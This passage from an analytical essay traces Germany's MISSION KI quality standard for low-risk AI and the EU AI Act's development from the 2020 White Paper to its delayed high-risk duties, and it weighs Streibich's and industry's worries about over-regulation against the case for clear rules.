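The most substantial follow-up in Germany is MISSION KI, a federal project that acatech led from May 2023 to December 2025. Streibich had left the academy's presidency the year before. The government provided 32.5 million euros, but that also paid for work on data sharing and support for start-ups, according to acatech's *MISSION KI*. In November 2023 the project announced a consortium to develop standards as the basis for a voluntary German quality seal (acatech, *Mission KI*, 2023).

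Two years later, on 26 November 2025, the partners presented the result in Berlin, a quality standard and an online testing portal, according to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025). VDE, an electrical engineering association that also tests products, developed the standard with PwC, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and Wrobel's institute. The standard is voluntary and covers systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. VDE's announcement describes a test report that companies can show to customers and investors, but it doesn't mention a seal.

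OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, explains the procedure. Suppose a company sells software for distributing electricity. It first describes the system and its purpose, and then works out how much protection the use requires on six points:

- data quality and protection
- non-discrimination
- transparency
- human oversight
- reliability
- cybersecurity

Transparency matters a lot here because operators and regulators need to understand why the power went where it did. Reliability matters too, as it always does. Non-discrimination matters little because the decisions rest on technical data.

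The company then grades the system from A to D on specific, observable points and backs the grades with documents and technical tests. Where the need for protection is high, only an A is enough. The system passes if it reaches the required grade on every relevant criterion. The result applies only to that version and lapses if the purpose changes, conditions shift substantially or the company significantly modifies the system.

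Much of this resembles the certification paper. The need for protection depends on the use, as criticality does, and the six points overlap heavily with the minimum criteria. Some of the same people were also involved. One source of the test criteria was a Fraunhofer catalogue, Houben, Mock and colleagues' *Leitfaden zur Gestaltung vertrauenswürdiger Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2021), which names Wrobel among its contributors. MISSION KI improved on the vague 2020 criteria, since a grade for an observable measure is much easier to check than a general question about transparency. Its rule on when results lapse is a clear but strict answer to the problem of changing systems, although it depends on the company noticing the change.

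A company can carry out the whole assessment itself, with an optional outside check. By the platform's definition, a self-assessment is not certification. A pass means that the company's measures appear appropriate, and the standard does not quantify the remaining risk. The association VDE offers companies workshops, support throughout the assessment and a jointly written report, according to its *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026). This help is useful to a small company, but an adviser who helps write the report is not an independent examiner of it.

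TÜV SÜD's test mark for low-risk AI is closer to what the platform meant by voluntary certification. According to the announcement in Quality Digest, its first applications include energy-saving automatic doors and driverless transport vehicles in warehouses. It is too early to judge demand for the mark or the MISSION KI standard. In January 2026 the OECD's catalogue listed no use cases for the standard, but the standard was only two months old and companies have to submit use cases themselves.

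The shortage of standards criticized in 2020 has eased only gradually. A German edition of an international quality model for AI systems appeared in November 2025 (DIN (2025)). The European standard for companies' quality management under the AI Act would give examiners concrete criteria for checking a company's processes. It was still a draft in early 2026, and DIN (2026) invited public comments on it until 20 April.

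## The EU White Paper, the AI Act and the worry about over-regulation

While the platform's working group was designing certificates in 2020, the European Commission was preparing a binding law. No direct reaction by Streibich to the Commission's White Paper or its AI Act proposal has been found. The available sources on the general subject are a paper by the steering committee he co-chaired, a paper on digital sovereignty that he co-wrote, and part of the bdvb interview.

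### From the White Paper to a draft law

The European Commission's *Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2020), the German edition of the White Paper, had no legal force. The Commission used it to collect reactions to a plan that, according to Wahl (2020) in *Commission*, aimed to promote the uptake of AI and address the risks of certain uses.

The Commission wanted new duties only for high-risk systems. A system would normally count as high-risk if it was used in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as health care or transport, and the particular use was also likely to create such a risk. Software that detects tumours would meet both conditions. A hospital's appointment software would meet only the first, and the Commission gave it as an example of a use that normally needs no new law. A few uses, including recruitment and remote biometric identification, would count as high-risk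 in any sector.

High-risk systems would have to pass a conformity assessment before sale. This could involve testing, inspection or certification, and examiners might look at the algorithms and training data. Systems that keep learning might need repeated assessments. Makers of all other systems could apply for a voluntary label, and those who used it would have to meet its requirements. The plan resembled the platform's mix of compulsory and voluntary certificates, but had two levels of risk instead of seven.

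In April 2021 the European Commission presented its draft law, *Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), which dropped the two conditions. A system would be high-risk if it was part of a product that already needed an outside safety check under EU law, or if its use appeared on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment, credit and policing. Providers would have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, document the system, keep logs, inform users and make human oversight possible. The system would also have to be accurate and secure.

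| | White Paper (2020) | Proposal (2021) | Act as adopted (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Risky use in a risky sector, plus a few exceptions | Parts of regulated products, plus a list of uses | Same structure, with an exemption for minor auxiliary tasks |
| Check before sale | Testing, inspection or certification, details open | Self-assessment for most listed uses, outside body for many products | Largely as proposed |
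| Other systems | Voluntary label | Voluntary codes of conduct, disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes | Largely as proposed |
| Bans | None proposed | A few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities | More practices, such as emotion recognition at work |
| General-purpose models | No separate rules | No separate rules | Separate duties |

The Commission's proposal differs most from the platform's scheme in who checks the systems. Heesen and colleagues wanted software that allocates university places to have a certificate from an accredited independent body. The Commission classed such software as high-risk but would have let its maker carry out the assessment alone. It would have allowed the same for credit scoring, where the working group wanted a public authority to certify the systems of dominant companies. The Commission required an outside body mainly for products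 that already needed one, and for remote biometric identification if the provider had not fully applied recognised standards. On these points the platform's experts asked for more control than the Commission did, so one can't read their warnings about over-regulation as opposition to the AI Act.

The proposal also allowed a system to change after its assessment without a new one, if the provider had described the changes in advance and included them in the original assessment. Any other substantial modification would require a new assessment. This is more practical than certifying a system after every update, but it helps only with changes the provider foresaw.

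The Commission proposed "regulatory sandboxes" for new ideas, in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Small providers and start-ups would get priority access. The draft let member states decide whether to set up a sandbox, but the adopted Act requires at least one per country.

### What the steering committee meant by over-regulation

The steering committee's position paper came out in November 2020, between the White Paper and the proposal. It is about how Germany and Europe can become more resilient after the pandemic, and most of it concerns data infrastructure, skills and getting research into companies. The paper isn't a reply to the Commission. The committee cites the Commission's data strategy, which appeared on the same day as the White Paper, but never mentions the White Paper.

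Certification takes up about a page in the second half. In the German version, Plattform Lernende Systeme says certification must not become an "Innovationshemmnis" (obstacle to innovation), so the committee wants to guarantee certain standards for AI systems while avoiding over-regulation. The committee favours certification but worries that it could be badly designed. It expects certification to benefit legal certainty, IT security and data protection, and thinks certificates can lead to better products. It also adopts the working group's graduated scale of intervention.

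A few pages earlier the committee calls for an "agile" regulatory system that would let Europe adopt technical advances quickly without compromising society's values and norms. The committee gives no example, so the phrase is vague. The most sensible reading is that the law should set the goals and leave technical details to standards, which experts can revise more easily. The AI Act takes this approach. For example, it requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose, and European standards organisations are supposed to work out how companies can show this.

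Members of the committee had different instincts. Andreas Goppelt of Ottobock, which makes artificial limbs, wrote in the same paper that the crisis forces people to question dogmas, including ethical ones. Regina Ammicht Quinn, the committee's ethicist, defended strong regulation in public that winter. Both could sign a sentence calling for standards and innovation but no over-regulation, but such a sentence doesn't specify which rule the Commission should drop.

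### Streibich on markets and infrastructure

In his interview with bdvb aktuell, Streibich warned that Europeans must not just talk while others develop the technology. He was referring to the ethical debate on AI and did not mention any law, so the warning was not a complaint about regulation.

When the interviewer asked what Europe should do, Willi Rugen called for more uniformity, because many European markets are still national. Streibich strongly agreed and said that when he ran Software AG, the company had 24 different payroll systems in 26 European countries. He wanted a single economic area with low barriers, so that European firms worth 40 to 80 billion could grow to 300 to 600 billion. In his view, Google and Facebook owe their success to their large home market. He would even have accepted Germany paying the EU another hundred billion a year, since he thought Germany would benefit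 most.

He was also concerned about infrastructure, judging Europe to be at least as far behind in networks, cloud services and data spaces as China had been in industrialisation ten years earlier. He feared that the United States might one day threaten to switch off Microsoft or Google unless Germany gave up Nord Stream 2, the gas pipeline from Russia, and that Europe would have no counterweight. He therefore wanted digital infrastructure that was independent of other powers.

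When Streibich was given an open invitation to say what was wrong with Europe, he talked about its fragmented market and its dependence on foreign technology. That doesn't prove he was happy with the Commission's plans, but his diagnosis differs from the usual complaint that Europe regulates too much. It also calls for different remedies, because abolishing a rule on AI would not have reduced the number of payroll systems.

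He returned to digital sovereignty in a paper with Henning Kagermann and Katrin Suder. *Digital Sovereignty* appeared on 12 April 2021, nine days before the AI Act proposal, according to its publication page. The German version, *Digitale Souveränität*, divides digital technology into eight levels, from raw materials and microchips up through cloud services and software to the European system of law and values.

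At the top level, they see the decisive question as whether Europe can turn its values into concrete rules for the single market that European, American and Asian companies would all have to follow. They think products with these values built in from the start can have an advantage over competitors. They reject both a Chinese-style firewall and a world in which powerful companies set the norms in practice.

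Kagermann and colleagues also complain that European platform providers face stricter regulation than the big international cloud companies, and ask for equal conditions. That could mean relaxing the rules for European providers or enforcing them against everyone. They lean towards enforcement, since they want global technology companies operating in Europe to accept European terms on cybersecurity, data protection and personal rights.

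In cybersecurity they go further and favour certification, with compulsory minimum standards for encryption in critical areas. They write that Germany and Europe have the skills to certify complex foreign systems, but that attempts often fail because manufacturers don't disclose the necessary documents or give full access. The same problem would arise with AI, since an examiner can assess little without seeing the training data or the model, and only a legal duty is likely to make a reluctant supplier provide access.

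The paper is a slightly imperfect source for Streibich's own views because it reports positions from conversations with more than thirty people, most of them company managers. It also recommends a joint industrial platform based on existing European products, including one from Software AG, where he sat on the supervisory board. Still, it is the clearest text under his name on binding rules, and it supports them where they apply to everyone in the market.

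### How others answered the White Paper

On the day the Commission published the White Paper, Achim Berg, president of the German digital industry association Bitkom, said the Commission had the right objectives but lacked the measures to achieve them (Bitkom, 2020). He thought research centres and a bit of funding would not be enough. In June the association sent detailed comments assessing the White Paper against the Commission's own aims of excellence and trust (Bitkom, 2020). Streibich has sat on Bitkom's executive committee, but these were statements by the association. Berg's impatience to build things resembles what Streibich told Rugen a few months later.

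Germany's federal government welcomed the White Paper and said it covered the main factors for realising the potential of AI and dealing with its risks. But the government considered the definition of high risk too narrow, because a dangerous use in an unlisted sector could escape the rules. Anja Karliczek, Streibich's co-chair, was a member of this government.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also wanted a finer classification of risks. In his opinion of June 2020, he wanted stricter protection and supported a moratorium on automatically recognising people in public spaces, but he also asked the Commission to show which gaps in existing law it wanted to fill and to avoid overlaps between authorities.

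The steering committee's position fell between these responses and was much less specific. It shared the government's wish for a graduated approach and industry's worry about obstacles. Visser's *Antonio Krüger*, a 2022 interview with the head of the German AI research centre DFKI, is headlined "Regulation must not stifle innovation". That line summarises half of the committee's position fairly well, but Streibich had nothing to do with it.

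### Which duties, for which systems, at what cost?

To assess a complaint about over-regulation, one needs to know which duty it concerns, which systems the duty covers and how much compliance costs. A duty is excessive if compliance costs more than the harm it prevents, or if a cheaper duty would prevent about as much harm. A compulsory audit of spam filters would be excessive by this standard. A requirement that developers of tumour-detection software test it on patients of different ages would probably not be excessive, since the tests are cheap compared with the harm from missed cancers.

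One complaint is that the law covers too many systems. In its impact assessment, the Commission assumed that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. The *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* found that under 30 percent of the systems it took from the platform's list would have fallen under any of the draft's rules. The list isn't representative, so this is only a rough check, but it doesn't support the idea that the draft would have restricted most German AI.

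The cost is harder to judge. The Commission estimated that the supplier of a typical high-risk system, priced at about 170,000 euros, would spend 6,000 to 7,000 euros on compliance and a further 3,000 to 7,500 euros on verification, or between 5 and 9 percent of the price in total. That seems tolerable for software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

The average doesn't show how unevenly the costs fall, though. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system from nothing costs 193,000 to 330,000 euros. Makers of medical devices already have such a system because the law requires one. A ten-person start-up that sells software for sorting job applications probably doesn't, and it may have to pay the whole cost before it finds its first customer. For such a company the worry about over-regulation is justified, and the platform's experts made the same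 point about the fixed costs of certification.

Companies also complain about overlapping laws. According to *Simplifying European AI Regulation (2025)*, an interview study, the AI Act causes particular difficulties where it overlaps with the EU's laws on medical devices, machinery and financial services. Small and medium-sized companies often struggle to find out which rules apply to a particular use of AI and how to prove compliance with several laws at once. A manufacturer of surgical robots, for example, may have to describe the same risk to the same examiner in two different ways to satisfy two laws. Requiring the second description is over-regulation in a fairly strict sense if it doesn't make anyone safer.

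In October 2025, the electrical and digital industry association ZVEI (2025) called for a much slimmer AI Act and fewer duplicate rules. It welcomed the German bill for implementing the Act, particularly the plan to use existing market authorities, which would let companies keep a single point of contact. ZVEI has an obvious interest in lighter regulation, but its complaint about duplication is better than the committee's general warning because ZVEI names the laws involved, so readers can check whether they overlap.

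### The case for clear rules

Regulation can also help innovation. Meinungsbarometer.info held a debate called *Europa will Künstliche Intelligenzen stärker regulieren* between November 2020 and January 2021, and the headline of Ammicht Quinn's contribution was that strong forms of regulation can be a competitive advantage and more. In the same debate Krüger, who later got the headline about stifling innovation, thought the EU's legal framework could serve as a blueprint for AI. He evidently didn't see the two views as contradictory.

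If a hospital wants tumour-detection software but doesn't know what the law will require in two years or who will be liable for a missed tumour, its lawyers may advise it to wait. With a clear law, the hospital knows what to ask for and the developer knows what to build, so the sale can go ahead. Complying costs the developer money, but the law also creates customers. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *KI-Regulierung* makes the general case in its subtitle, "clear rules for progress". The people it introduces include staff of Telefónica Germany and the industry federation BDI, who have no professional reason to favour regulation.

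Someone with Streibich's priorities also had good reasons to want an EU regulation on AI, even if he disliked parts of the Commission's proposal. Streibich did not make this argument himself. Without an EU law, member states could each have passed their own, and a developer might have faced up to 27 sets of rules, which would have repeated the payroll problem. The AI Act is largely a single-market law, and it applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, as Kagermann and colleagues wanted rules based on European values to do.

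All this depends on the rules being clear. The *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* could not always establish whether a provision of the draft applied. A small company has little chance of doing so, and will either pay for advice or stay out of the market. Vague rules can therefore cost nearly as much as strict ones while protecting people less.

In his foreword to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Fortschrittsbericht 2022* (2022), Jan Wörner argues that it is practically impossible to set out all the conditions for new technologies in advance, so regulation should leave room to learn where AI creates value and where it needs limits. The AI Act's history supports his point, because the Commission's 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and a year and a half later ChatGPT made them the centre of the debate.

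### The law since 2024

The final AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, partly satisfied both sides. Legislators exempted listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories, unless the system profiles people. They also added duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks to society. Fines for banned practices can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

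The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products, but they were delayed, mainly because the standards were late. Without standards, companies knew that their systems had to be accurate and robust but had no agreed way to show it. In November 2025 the Commission therefore proposed a delay in its "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. The duties would start no later than December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products. At the end of July 2026, Bergt (2026) reported in *Wasserzeichen fürs KI-Bild* ("Watermarks for AI Images") that further parts of the Act would take effect in early August but that important rules had been postponed.

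This is a problem for the idea of agile regulation. The law left the details to standards so that it would stay flexible, but the standards turned out to be the slowest part. Companies that prepared early gained little from it, and job applicants rejected by software have to wait longer for the Act's protection.

Industry has kept up the pressure. The left-wing newspaper junge Welt reports in *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«* that Siemens chief Roland Busch threatened to direct most of a planned billion euros of AI investment to the United States and China if the Act stayed as it was. ZVEI's head, Gunther Kegel, called additional laws for industrial AI superfluous for now. Such threats show that large companies expect high costs, but they are also a bargaining tactic. The main high-risk duties had still not taken effect by December 2026, so nobody could yet measure their costs or the harm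 they prevent. The evidence so far supports the criticism that the law is late and unclear much better than the criticism that it is too strict.

The platform has treated the question as open. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act*, an interview from 2025, starts by asking whether Europe has put itself in shackles or can turn the guard rails into an advantage. Corina Apachiţe of Aumovio, the car supplier that Continental had just spun off, begins her answer by saying that the Act has created a clear framework for the use of AI. Her opinion carries some weight because her company has to comply. But unlike a start-up, a supplier of that size can afford specialists to interpret the framework.

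The German government has become less patient with regulation. In September 2026 Thomas Jarzombek, state secretary for digital affairs, warned that Europe was focusing too much on regulation and falling behind the United States and China in developing AI (Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026)). He also wanted companies to invest more in AI data centres. Streibich had called for independent infrastructure of this kind in 2020, and Europe could have built it however strict the AI Act was.
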